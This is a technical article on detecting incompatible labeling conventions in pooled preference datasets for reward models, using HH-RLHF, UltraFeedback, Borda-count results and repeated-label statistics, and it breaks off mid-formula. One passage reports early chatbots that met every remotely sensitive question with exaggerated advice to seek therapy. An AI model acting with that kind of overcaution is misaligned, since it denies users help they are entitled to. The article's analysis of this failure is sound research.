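# Detecting Incompatible Labeling Conventions in Pooled Preference Datasets

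## Preference data, reward models and labeling conventions

Preference data are records of which of two AI responses a judge found better. Developers use them to train reward models, which give a response a numerical score. They use these scores to train a chatbot or to pick the best of several candidate answers. Human judgments are expensive, so developers often merge comparisons from several sources into one training set, called a pooled dataset, or pool. Annotators from different sources did not always judge "better" by the same standard. One group may have favored thorough answers and another brief ones, and a reward model trained on both gets conflicting labels for the same kind of answer. An auditor checks a pool for subsets whose standard conflicts with the one the developer wants the model to learn.

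### From comparisons to scores

Each example in a preference dataset consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking which response is better. The annotator may be a paid worker, a website visitor or another language model. Some annotators grade their preference on a scale instead of just picking a response. Lambert's *Lecture 8* shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no tie, so annotators must favor one response. Almost everyone reduces these grades to a "chosen" and a "rejected" response before training.

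The usual reward model is a language model with an added output layer that produces a single number. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives its training rule from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r_c for the score of the chosen response and r_r for the score of the rejected one. The probability that a judge prefers the chosen response is then a logistic function of the difference:

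P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_c − r_r) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_c − r_r))

Training adjusts the model to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average over all pairs of

Loss = −log σ(r_c − r_r)

Suppose the model gives the chosen response a score of 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the label were reversed, the same scores would give it a probability of 0.27 and a loss of 1.31. The size of the gradient on each score equals one minus the probability the model gave to the label, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. A label that contradicts the model's current ranking therefore produces a larger gradient than one that agrees with it. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. The formula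 also has no term for who gave the label or under what instructions.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a language model to follow requests, then collect preference pairs and fit a reward model to them. In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that its scores rise. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, write the goal of that step as

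maximize: average reward − η × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's answers have drifted from those of the starting model, and η sets the price of drifting. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. Some laboratories now prefer generative reward models, language models that act as judges, and these too learn from pools: *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), on a model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes one that trained on three merged sources.

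### What a pool contains

Dong and colleagues pooled ten public datasets, filtered out roughly a tenth of the data, and published the pool's make-up. Lengths are averages in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

| Source | Pairs | Labeled by | Length of preferred response | Length of rejected response |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| UltraFeedback | 340,025 | GPT-4 | 279.5 | 211.1 |
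| UltraInteract | 161,927 | GPT-4 | 396.6 | 416.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 115,396 | Humans | 82.2 | 73.6 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 93,301 | Humans | 173.6 | 88.8 |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,156 | GPT-3.5 | 427.6 | 400.6 |
| HelpSteer | 37,131 | Humans | 116.4 | 89.3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF-30K | 26,874 | Humans | 70.4 | 74.6 |
| Capybara | 14,811 | GPT-4 | 348.4 | 401.9 |
| OpenOrca | 6,926 | GPT-4 | 165.4 | 260.5 |
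| Argilla-Math | 2,418 | GPT-4 | 276.5 | 265.3 |

The pool contains 848,965 pairs. Humans labeled 272,702 of them, about 32%, and two OpenAI models labeled the rest. UltraFeedback supplies 40% of the pairs. In the Stanford data, the preferred response is on average almost twice as long as the rejected one, while in OpenOrca it is about a third shorter. The two sources also have different prompts, so these averages do not prove that the annotators disagreed about length. Still, a model that used only length would learn to prefer longer responses from the Stanford data and shorter ones from OpenOrca.

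The largest pools have since grown. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million after curation. Language models wrote the prompt, the responses or both in over 99% of the full collection. Most published pools are far smaller. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports 82,000 pairs from two human-labeled datasets and in-house data. Its successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), reuses the three sources of Nemotron 3 Nano: human-labeled comparisons, votes from a public website and synthetic safety data. Older datasets also remain in use. The 148,211 pairs in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) come largely from versions of UltraFeedback and HelpSteer.

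Some recent experiments deliberately mix human and machine labels. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) started with 155,577 human-labeled pairs, had a language model relabel them, and combined portions of the two sets. The human and machine labels matched on 68% of the pairs.

Eight public datasets recur in research on this subject:

- HH-RLHF, from Anthropic. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers talk to a model and choose the more helpful and honest response at each step or, in a separate task of provoking bad behavior, the more harmful one.
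- UltraFeedback. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *UltraFeedback*, took 63,967 instructions with four model responses each and had GPT-4 score every response for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.
- HelpSteer2, from NVIDIA, holds about 10,000 examples with human ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity; *Diverging Preferences* (2024) puts the workforce at roughly 1,000 people in the United States.
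- PRISM contains conversations about values with 21 language models, from annotators whom its makers balanced by demographic group, according to Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*.
- Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) pairs two comments under the same Reddit post, from 18 of the site's forums, and counts as better the one that more users favored.
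- LMArena, now called Arena, is a public website where visitors compare the answers of two models and vote; it has released some of the votes as datasets.
- Community Alignment is the dataset of Zhang and colleagues: 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries, with more than 2,500 sets of responses that at least ten people judged.
- MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons with four annotators each, who also judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately.

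### Labeling conventions and the target standard

A labeling convention is the rule, written or unwritten, by which a group of annotators or an automated judge decides which response is better. In SHP, the more popular response is preferred. *WorldPM* (2025) applies a similar rule to StackExchange, Reddit and Quora, preferring the reply with the higher total of upvotes minus downvotes. In Code-Preference-Pairs, one of the four sources for the roughly 109,000-pair pool in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), the better program is the one without a deliberately inserted bug. The training datasets in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) include some labeled by a majority of annotators, some labeled by one person, and one labeled by upvote counts.

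Conventions also differ in how fully they are written down. Cui and colleagues gave GPT-4 a document that explains each score from 1 to 5 for each of the four qualities. Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers interpret helpfulness and harmlessness "as they see fit", so the finer points of their convention are recorded only in the workers' choices. Commercial laboratories write detailed instructions, but Lambert notes that outsiders normally don't see them.

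The target standard is the convention that the reward model is meant to learn. Someone has to choose it, because counting labels in the pool cannot establish which convention the developer wants. Two conventions are incompatible if they systematically give opposite labels on some identifiable kind of pair. Different wording alone does not make them incompatible. For example, a guideline that puts accuracy first and one that puts clarity first agree whenever the accurate response is also the clear one. Incompatible labels can still be good labels. The workers who picked the more harmful response in HH-RLHF did what Bai and colleagues asked, and swapping the preferred and rejected responses in their pairs makes the same judgments usable for training harmlessness.

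### One label, four possible causes

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen and paracetamol together. The short response is that most adults can take both at the normal dose of each. The long response gives the same answer in two hundred words, with warnings about stomach ulcers, kidney disease and pregnancy, and a suggestion to ask a pharmacist. The developer's target standard is to prefer the shorter of two correct answers, but the long one is labeled "chosen" in the pooled dataset.

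The label may be a mistake. Perhaps the annotator followed the developer's standard and meant to choose the short answer but clicked the wrong button, or a script later swapped two columns. The annotator would correct the label if shown the pair again. This is a label error, meaning a label that is inconsistent with the annotator's own convention.

Random noise looks the same in the data. If the long answer had only one sentence more than the short one, an annotator would find almost nothing to choose between them and might pick one today and the other tomorrow. Neither choice would be an error, and the Bradley-Terry model allows for both because it predicts a nearly even split when two scores are nearly equal. Such cases are common. In MultiPref, where annotators could declare a tie, *ResponseRank* (2025) found ties in 26% of the annotations after removing pairs with very long texts. A form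 without that option would have recorded these ties as preferences that look like any others.

Even when the long answer is shown in full, two annotators may disagree because their tastes differ. Both are told to choose the more helpful response, but one values the warnings and the other regards them as padding. Each follows the instruction and would give the same label again next month. Researchers call disagreement that comes from such stable differences between people "persistent disagreement".

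The remaining possibility is that the labeling conventions differ. The pair came from a vendor that instructs its annotators to prefer the response that mentions relevant risks. Any annotator who follows this rule will choose the long answer, so more careful labeling makes the vendor's labels contradict the target more reliably. Extra labels from the same vendor would average out mistakes and arbitrary choices between nearly equal responses, but they would reproduce this conflict.

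Taste and convention are not always distinct. If most of a vendor's annotators happen to like caveats, their shared taste works as an unwritten convention. For an audit, the useful test is whether the disagreement can be predicted from the group of annotators and the kind of pair, which takes more than one row of data to establish. Similarly, Liu and colleagues point out that cycles, where a pool ranks A over B, B over C and C over A, can come from near ties, subjective tasks with several defensible answers, or conflicting groups of annotators.

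Two labeling conventions usually conflict on only some of a source's pairs. A vendor that rewards warnings and a developer that rewards brevity will both reject an answer that gives the wrong drug dose, and their conventions don't conflict on a request for a birthday poem. They disagree when both answers are correct and only one carries caveats. Suppose such pairs make up 15% of the vendor's data, and the vendor's labels match the target on 10% of them and on 95% of everything else. Overall agreement is then 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.95, or about 82%. A vendor with no conflict, whose staff mislabeled 18% of pairs at random, would have the same overall agreement.

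Published agreement rates don't show why a reward model disagrees with a dataset's labels. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked five open datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, the model scored the chosen response higher in only 70–80% of pairs. They suspect that some choices were arbitrary or made between nearly identical responses. That is plausible, but mismatches concentrated in one kind of pair could produce the same percentage. The reward model was also trained on a mixture of preference datasets, so its scores reflect a blend of labeling conventions.

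### What the auditor knows about each pair

An auditor can be in one of three situations. In the easiest, every pair has a source tag that records the dataset, vendor, guideline version or judge it came from. Anyone who merges the ten datasets of Dong and colleagues can keep such a tag by adding one column. A tag can still be too coarse. For example, "HH-RLHF" covers both workers who chose the better response and workers who chose the worse one.

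In other pools, the auditor knows which annotator gave each label but not what instructions that person followed. The auditor can then compare how different annotators label, if each person gave enough labels. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) analyzed MultiPref annotator by annotator and found 80 people with enough labels for its analysis, meaning at least 50 in one part of the data and 10 in another.

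Often the auditor has neither, only a file of prompts with chosen and rejected responses. Djuhera and colleagues complain that open datasets tend to give little information about individual pairs, and that some contain only binary choices, with no indication of how much better the chosen response was. The auditor then has to detect any hidden convention from the texts and labels alone, which limits what they can infer.

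## How conflicting conventions enter a pool and what a reward model learns from them

Conflicting labels can enter a pool when annotators receive different instructions or interpret the same instruction differently, or when software garbles their judgments. HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback contain documented cases of all three. A reward model must fit the merged labels with one score per response. A theorem connected to voting theory describes what that score measures.

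### Opposite instructions

Bai and colleagues used nearly the same interface for HH-RLHF's two opposite tasks. In the helpfulness task, they told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check many facts. In the red-teaming task, workers tried to provoke harmful responses and might, for example, ask for help planning a bank robbery. They were told to pick the more harmful response because the conversation continued from their choice, and the researchers wanted workers to be able to fully trick the model. In early trials of the opposite rule, some workers found it confusing to pick the less harmful response while trying to provoke harm and often made errors.

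Even with the red-teaming labels swapped, the two parts still conflict, because refusing a request is often both the safest response and the least helpful one. Bai and colleagues measured the conflict by training reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the share of helpfulness data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. Models trained on only one kind of data scored "significantly worse than chance" on the other. A model that had learned nothing relevant would score about 50%, so a score well below that means the model learned a preference that the other dataset reverses.

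In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) ran a similar test and got a milder result. They also gave each reward model pairs of responses to jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer) and counted how often it scored the harmful response above the safe one.

| Training data | Scored the harmful answer higher | Agreed with helpfulness labels |
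|---|---:|---:|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Their harmlessness model matched the helpfulness labels on 49.5% of pairs, which is about chance rather than below it. The two teams trained different models, which may explain the gap. A score far below 50% is good evidence of incompatible conventions, but a score near 50% is ambiguous, because a model that agrees with the labels on half the pairs and reverses them on the other half would also score about 50%. The model trained on both parts scored between the other two on each measure.

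Large models handled the mixture better in Bai and colleagues' experiments. When they gave the harmlessness data ten times the weight, helpfulness accuracy fell by 7.4% in their smallest model, with 13 million parameters, and by 1.5% in their largest, with 52 billion. They suggest that a reward model may first identify the type of request and then apply the matching standard. They also mixed in comparisons of text summaries, and large models performed as well on both tasks as models trained on either alone, which suggests that merging sources is harmless when their conventions don't conflict.

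Swapping labels also could not make up for the lack of good, sophisticated replies to harmful requests in the red-teaming data. Workers always steered toward the worse response, so models could learn what to avoid but saw few examples of what to say instead. Bai and colleagues partly attribute a flaw in some of the team's early chatbots to this practice: they answered every remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated advice to seek therapy or professional help.

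### A scoring bug

GPT-4 gave each UltraFeedback response four ratings, plus a critique with an overall score of up to 10. The developers of Zephyr, an open chatbot, used the overall score to choose the preferred responses. In late 2023, the data-tools company Argilla was preparing to train its own chatbot, Notus, on the same data. Argilla's *Introducing Notus* reports that staff sorted the preferred responses by score, read some of those at the top and found that many were poor. They then displayed GPT-4's critiques next to the scores and found that some scathing critiques had a score of 10.

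*Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (dvsrepo, 2023), a bug report from Argilla's repair effort, attributes the problem to a fault in the overall scores. Responses that had earned the lowest score, 1 or less, appeared in the data with high scores, often 10. A colleague ran the critiques through a sentiment classifier and found about 1,800 responses with a top score and a negative critique. That count is rough, since the classifier labeled one critique positive with 99% confidence even though the critique faulted the response for providing no output. Argilla later estimated that about 2,000 examples were affected, or about 3% of the dataset's instructions if each example belongs to a different one.

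The bug report proposed dividing the faulty scores by ten. For Notus, Argilla instead dropped the overall score and ranked responses by the average of GPT-4's four separate ratings. This changed the preferred response in about half of all cases, far more than the bug can account for. Some of the changes may involve ties or near ties, but Argilla had mostly replaced one labeling convention with another. Notus then beat Zephyr on AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark. The two models differed only in their preference data, but the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing the bad scores and how much from the new convention. Argilla left open whether the overall score or the average would work better once the faulty scores were fixed. Both rules also settle conflicts between qualities. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that labeling a single response as preferred forces a choice between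 helpfulness and safety whenever they conflict.

The faulty labels were errors, since GPT-4's critiques contradicted them, but they were not random. The bug favored responses that GPT-4 had rated nearly worthless, so in a file of only chosen and rejected responses, the labels would look as if they came from a source with a strange but consistent convention. Argilla could identify this as a bug because the dataset still contained the critiques.

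### Different criteria under the same instruction

Bai and colleagues gave workers little guidance on these terms, and agreed with the workers on only about 63% of a sample of pairs. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) investigated why labels in HH-RLHF might be unreliable. They took eight reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a public test of such models, and counted how many gave the human-preferred response in each pair the higher score.

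None of the eight models agreed with the human label on 7.1% of pairs, and between one and three agreed on another 18.7%. The paper treats these two groups, 25.8% of the data, as unreliable. Unreliable pairs made up 39% of the harmlessness part and 21% of the helpfulness part. All eight models agreed with the human label on only 37% of pairs.

A committee vote doesn't show why a disagreement occurs, so Yeh and colleagues had three new annotators judge 160 pairs, 40 from each of four levels of agreement. The annotators could call both responses good or both bad, and they explained their choices. The researchers then sorted the problem cases by cause. The columns below cover pairs where the whole committee and most of the new annotators opposed the original label, pairs where most annotators called both responses bad, and pairs from groups with low agreement among the annotators.

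| Source of unreliability | Committee and annotators opposed the label | Both responses bad | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Labeling mistake | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both responses | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Misinformation or irrelevance in both | 9% | 36% | 4% |

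Some of the original labels were plain mistakes. When a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the original annotator preferred a reply that advised asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys. Other questions were subjective, such as requests for travel tips where one response suggested shopping and the other a zoo. Annotators also used different criteria, with some preferring a direct answer and others a response that first asked the user for more information. Some had different thresholds, so they noticed the same flaw but disagreed about how much it mattered. When both responses were harmful or useless, the original annotator still had to choose one, and the choice could be arbitrary.

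Of the causes of disagreement, annotators' use of different criteria comes closest to incompatible conventions. If some annotators consistently choose follow-up questions and others consistently choose direct answers, their labels will conflict on every pair that offers this choice. Differences in criteria and thresholds together account for 66% of the cases where the new annotators disagreed, while simple mistakes account for 2%. Mistakes are the main cause only where the entire committee opposed the label. These percentages come from small samples, and the 64% figure describes a subset of only 40 pairs.

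The 25.8% figure is also not the share of wrong labels, because the committee's models, like the reward model that Djuhera and colleagues used, reflect the conventions of their own training data, which included UltraFeedback.

Yeh and colleagues used their findings to clean the dataset. They flipped the labels that all eight models on the committee opposed, removed harmlessness pairs whose labels only one to three models supported, and kept the rest. They then trained one chatbot on the cleaned data and another on the original. GPT-4o judged the first chatbot's answers to be as good or better on 77 of 100 prompts. This result supports the cleaning as a whole but not every flip, because even where most of the new annotators sided with the committee, 36% of cases had a cause other than a labeling mistake.

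### Two conventions, one score

Suppose a pool contains many pairs with a thorough answer and a terse one, like the two answers about ibuprofen and paracetamol. Annotators who follow convention A supply 60% of the labels and prefer the thorough answer 90% of the time. The other 40% come from annotators who follow convention B and prefer the terse answer 90% of the time. The share of labels that favor the thorough answer is then

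0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap that best fits a 58% preference is the logarithm of the odds:

ln(0.58 / 0.42) = 0.32

Labels from A alone would give a gap of ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20, and labels from B alone would give −2.20. Pooling the labels makes two strong, opposite preferences look like one weak preference. The fitted gap also differs from the weighted average of the two separate gaps, which is 0.44, because the fit averages probabilities, not scores.

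A single group of annotators who slightly favored thorough answers would produce the same 58% and the same gap. The training loss would also be the same, at 0.680 per pair, barely better than the 0.693 from predicting 50% for every pair. Training on A's labels alone would give a loss of 0.325. A developer who looks only at the pooled figures could easily conclude that the pairs are hard to judge or the labels are noisy.

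A small reward gap can still change a chatbot's behavior greatly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal solution of the reinforcement learning step, in which training multiplies the odds of one response over another by e^(gap/η), where η is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If η is 0.1, a gap of 0.32 multiplies the odds by about 25, so a model that started out giving the thorough and the terse answer equally often ends up giving the thorough answer 96% of the time. Convention B has almost no influence on the result, even though it supplied 40% of the labels.

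### Ranking by Borda count

With more than two possible responses, the outcome also depends on what else is in the pool. Siththaranjan and colleagues study this under the name "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the labels but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. The annotator's convention is an example. They prove that a reward model trained in the usual way ranks responses by their Borda count, a score named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. For a response a in a set of n alternatives, it is the average probability of winning a comparison:

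Borda(a) = (1/n) × the sum, over all alternatives b, of P(a beats b)

By the theorem, response a has a higher fitted score than response b exactly when Borda(a) is higher than Borda(b). This assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can assign any score to each response.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that works for any fixed way of sampling the alternatives. At the minimum of the training loss, raising or lowering a response's score slightly no longer helps. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for every response a,

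average over b of σ(r_a − r_b) = average over b of P(a beats b)

The right side is the Borda count, and the left side is the average win rate that the model predicts for a. The left side always rises with r_a, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Training can therefore match every response's average win rate and still get individual comparisons wrong.

Adding one response to the earlier example shows how this can happen. The new response is a sloppy version of the terse answer, identical except for some spelling mistakes. Annotators under both conventions prefer the clean terse answer to the sloppy one 90% of the time. Those who follow A prefer the thorough answer to either terse one 90% of the time, and those who follow B have the reverse preference at the same rate. All three pairings appear equally often in the pool.

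| Response | Beats thorough | Beats terse | Beats sloppy | Average win rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Thorough | – | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Terse | 42% | – | 90% | 66% |
| Sloppy | 42% | 10% | – | 26% |

The terse answer now has the highest average, so the reward model ranks it first. Its fitted score was 0.32 below the thorough answer's and is now 0.23 above it. No annotator changed their mind, and the thorough answer still wins 58% of direct comparisons with the terse one. The terse answer rose because it easily beats a worse version of itself. If η is 0.1 and all three answers start out equally likely, the trained chatbot would now give the terse answer about 91% of the time.

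*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) makes this dependence explicit by weighting each opponent in the Borda count by how often the pool samples it. Those weights depend on which models wrote the responses and how the developer filtered them. Halpern and colleagues note that language models tend to produce many slight variants of a few answers, so near-duplicates like the sloppy answer are common. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, but it requires choosing a measure of similarity first. For an audit, this means a reward model's ranking may change after a merge just because the new source brought different responses, even if both sources follow the same convention.

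Processing the labels before training can also change the ranking. Many developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority verdict. In the example, the thorough answer wins a majority against both of the others, so a model trained on majority verdicts would put it first again. This amounts to another voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks candidates by how many head-to-head contests they win. It also removes convention B's labels against the thorough answer from the data.

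Ordinary inconsistency is less damaging. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the fitted ranking still follows the average value annotators place on each response if hidden factors only add independent random variation of the same kind to those values. Opposing conventions break this assumption because they shift values together, raising those of some kinds of response and lowering those of others. The ranking can then give too little weight to the strong interests of a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The information is a minor nuisance to the majority and very valuable to the rest, but each comparison records only which response won. Even with unlimited labels of this kind, no method can always recover the average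 value.

The theorem assumes that each score can be set independently, but a real reward model produces all its scores from the same parameters. This can help, because a network can learn from the wording of prompts to apply one standard to dangerous requests and another to everyday ones, as Bai and colleagues suspect their larger models did. The network can't separate the conventions this way when both cover the same kinds of prompts and responses, as in the example of thorough and terse answers. Shared parameters could also, in principle, let a conflict over length distort scores on pairs where length was never in dispute. Halpern and colleagues discuss a proof that a simple linear reward model can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees on which is better, because fitting other comparisons takes priority.

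## What the data must record for a conflict to be detectable

The earlier 60/40 pool of annotators who favor thorough or terse answers produces the same 58% split as a single group with a weak preference, and collecting more labels of the same kind wouldn't make the two cases distinguishable. To separate the two populations, an auditor needs information that most preference datasets leave out, such as who gave each label, how that person answers when asked again, and whether they would have preferred not to choose.

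### Three quantities behind one percentage

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly what is missing. They assume that each annotator has a stable type z, which might be a set of values, a rubric or a way of reading the task. Shown a pair, the annotator's answer is +1 (the first response is better), −1 (the second is better) or 0 (neither, which covers ties, refusals and pairs the annotator can't compare). Write m(z) for the average answer of type z, and a(z) for how often that type answers 0. Three numbers then describe the population's response to the pair:

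- average preference, μ: the mean of m(z) over annotators
- persistent disagreement, τ: the variance of m(z) over annotators
- non-binary share, α: the mean of a(z) over annotators

Persistent disagreement, τ, depends only on how far apart the annotators' long-run averages are. An annotator whose own labels vary adds to the variance of the labels but not to τ.

A forced-choice form has no 0, so the model assumes that annotators who would have answered 0 pick a side at random. The share of labels for the first response is then (1 + μ)/2, whatever the values of τ and α. Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous forced choices determine μ and nothing else. The other two can take any nonnegative values that satisfy

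α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

Three very different populations, for example, all split 50/50 on a pair:

| Population | τ | α | Labels for the first response | Annotators who contradict themselves on a second try | "Neither" answers, if the form allowed them |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyone wavers between the two | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always choose the first, half always the second | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
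| No one has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A developer might average out the noise in the first case, choose between two conventions in the second, and drop the pair in the third. Any test that uses only anonymous forced choices to tell two such populations apart will be wrong at least half the time for one of them, however many labels it has. At 58%, μ is 0.16 and τ could be anything from 0 to 0.974, so the labels fit both complete agreement on a noisy standard and an almost total split.

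The assumption that undecided annotators choose at random makes forced-choice labels look more informative than they may be. Suppose 26% of annotators see a tie, the share that *ResponseRank* found in MultiPref, and three quarters of them pick the longer response. Even if the others are evenly divided, 56.5% of the labels will favor the longer response. An auditor who doesn't know how annotators break ties can't recover even the average preference.

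Near-even splits can also hide a strong preference. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close in value from those where the difference is hard to notice. Annotators might all reject a fluent answer with a buried factual error if they saw the error, yet split evenly because most of them miss it. If noticing the error is a matter of chance, they will also label the pair inconsistently when they see it again, as people with no preference do. Repeated labels therefore can't reveal the preference, but written reasons or a careful check of the same pair might.

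Anonymous labels still have some value. According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), the labels determine how often each response beats each alternative, and a Bradley-Terry fit finds the scores that best approximate those rates. Sometimes no set of scores can match the rates exactly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds around any closed loop of comparisons must add up to zero. In the earlier example with a thorough, a terse and a sloppy answer, the log odds are 0.32 for thorough over terse, 2.20 for terse over sloppy, and −0.32 for sloppy over thorough. They total 2.20, so no single Bradley-Terry standard could have produced the labels.

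However, a nonzero loop doesn't prove that conventions conflict. Xing shows that annotators who share one standard will produce such loops if they notice some differences more easily than others. Xing also finds loops larger than sampling noise in Chatbot Arena votes. The test also needs many labels on several responses to the same prompt, which pools of one-off comparisons rarely have.

### Asking the same annotator twice

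A second label from the same person supplies the missing quantity. Code the labels as +1 and −1. The product of two labels is 1 if they agree and −1 if they differ, so for any two labels U and V

P(U ≠ V) = (1 − average of U × V) / 2

Take two different annotators first. Their labels are independent and each has mean μ, so the average product is μ²:

disagreement between annotators = (1 − μ²) / 2

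Now take two labels from one annotator of type z. If the second is a fresh judgment, the average product for that person is m(z)². Averaged over all annotators, this becomes μ² + τ, because the mean of a square equals the square of the mean plus the variance:

disagreement within annotators = (1 − μ² − τ) / 2

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

disagreement between annotators − disagreement within annotators = τ / 2

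In the 60/40 pool, annotators who follow convention A choose the thorough answer 90% of the time, so their average answer is 0.8. For convention B it is −0.8. The numbers are then

- average preference: 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16
- disagreement between annotators: (1 − 0.16²) / 2 = 0.487
- disagreement within annotators: 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18
- persistent disagreement: 2 × (0.487 − 0.18) = 0.614

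If everyone instead shared one noisy standard and chose the thorough answer 58% of the time, annotators would contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, so both rates would be 0.487 and the gap would be zero. The two populations produce identical anonymous labels, but they are easy to tell apart with a modest number of repeats.

The number of repeated labels an auditor needs depends on whether the verdict is about each pair or an average over many pairs. Saravanan and colleagues give a sample size that guarantees a correct verdict on every pair. For one pair whose true values lie 0.15 away from the auditor's cutoffs, 95% confidence takes about 6,800 repeated labels and 27,000 single ones, too many to collect in practice. The identity also holds for averages over many pairs. Suppose an auditor takes 400 pairs, each offering a thorough and a terse answer, and collects two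 labels from one annotator and one from another on each pair. In the 60/40 pool, the estimated gap would be about 0.31 with a standard error of 0.03. The error grows if only a few people supply the labels, since each person follows just one convention. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data, so its performance on real annotators is still an open question.

Averaging over all repeated pairs can also hide a conflict that affects only some of them. If only 15% of the repeated pairs offer a choice between a thorough response and a terse one, and annotators agree on a standard for the rest, the gap shrinks from 0.31 to about 0.05, which is hard to distinguish from chance with 400 pairs. An auditor should therefore calculate the gap separately for each kind of pair on which conventions might differ.

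A source tag can sometimes substitute for repeats. If one vendor's staff all follow A and another's all follow B, and both label the same pairs, the auditor will see 90% from one vendor and 10% from the other. The variance between the sources' average answers is again 0.614. In general, this figure is a lower bound on persistent disagreement, because annotators within a source may also differ.

### Linking labels without repeating a question

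In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) ask what a developer needs to know about annotators to train one model for people whose preferences differ. They argue that the natural goal is the average reward across user types. Siththaranjan and colleagues had proved that anonymous comparisons can't always recover this average, and Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues extend the proof to a broader class of preference models, including Bradley-Terry.

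In the 60/40 pool, for example, the thorough answer's average score advantage is 0.44. Now suppose that 80% of annotators choose the thorough answer 72.25% of the time, and the other 20% choose the terse one 99% of the time. The thorough answer still gets 58% of the labels, but its average advantage is −0.15 because the minority so strongly prefers the terse one. The same labels therefore fit two populations, and a different response has the higher average score in each.

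To get around this, Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels that they know come from the same person, even on different prompts. They train a model to predict how likely one person is to make both choices. For a single pair of responses, let J₁ be the probability that the same person would choose the second response twice, and J₂ the probability of choosing it once and then the other. The variance of the choice probability across people is

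J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²

In the 60/40 pool, with the thorough answer as the second response, this is 0.49 − 0.58² = 0.154, exactly a quarter of τ. The factor is four because probabilities range from 0 to 1 and the average answers from −1 to 1. Shirali and colleagues convert this figure into an estimated variance of rewards and use it to correct the training objective. The conversion is approximate and would give 2.7 here, when the true variance is 4.6, so the method is better at detecting large differences than at measuring their size.

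An audit can detect the conflict without any annotator seeing the same question twice. If two unrelated prompts each have a thorough and a terse answer, a single annotator in the 60/40 pool picks the same kind of answer on both 82% of the time, while two annotators judging one prompt each pick the same kind only 51% of the time. An annotator ID and a way to recognize thorough answers are therefore enough to reveal the conflict, provided that each annotator applies the same convention to both prompts.

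Recovering the average reward itself takes more labels per person. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, write the score gap of someone who chooses a response with probability p as an infinite sum:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = the sum over k = 1, 2, 3, … of (pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ) / k

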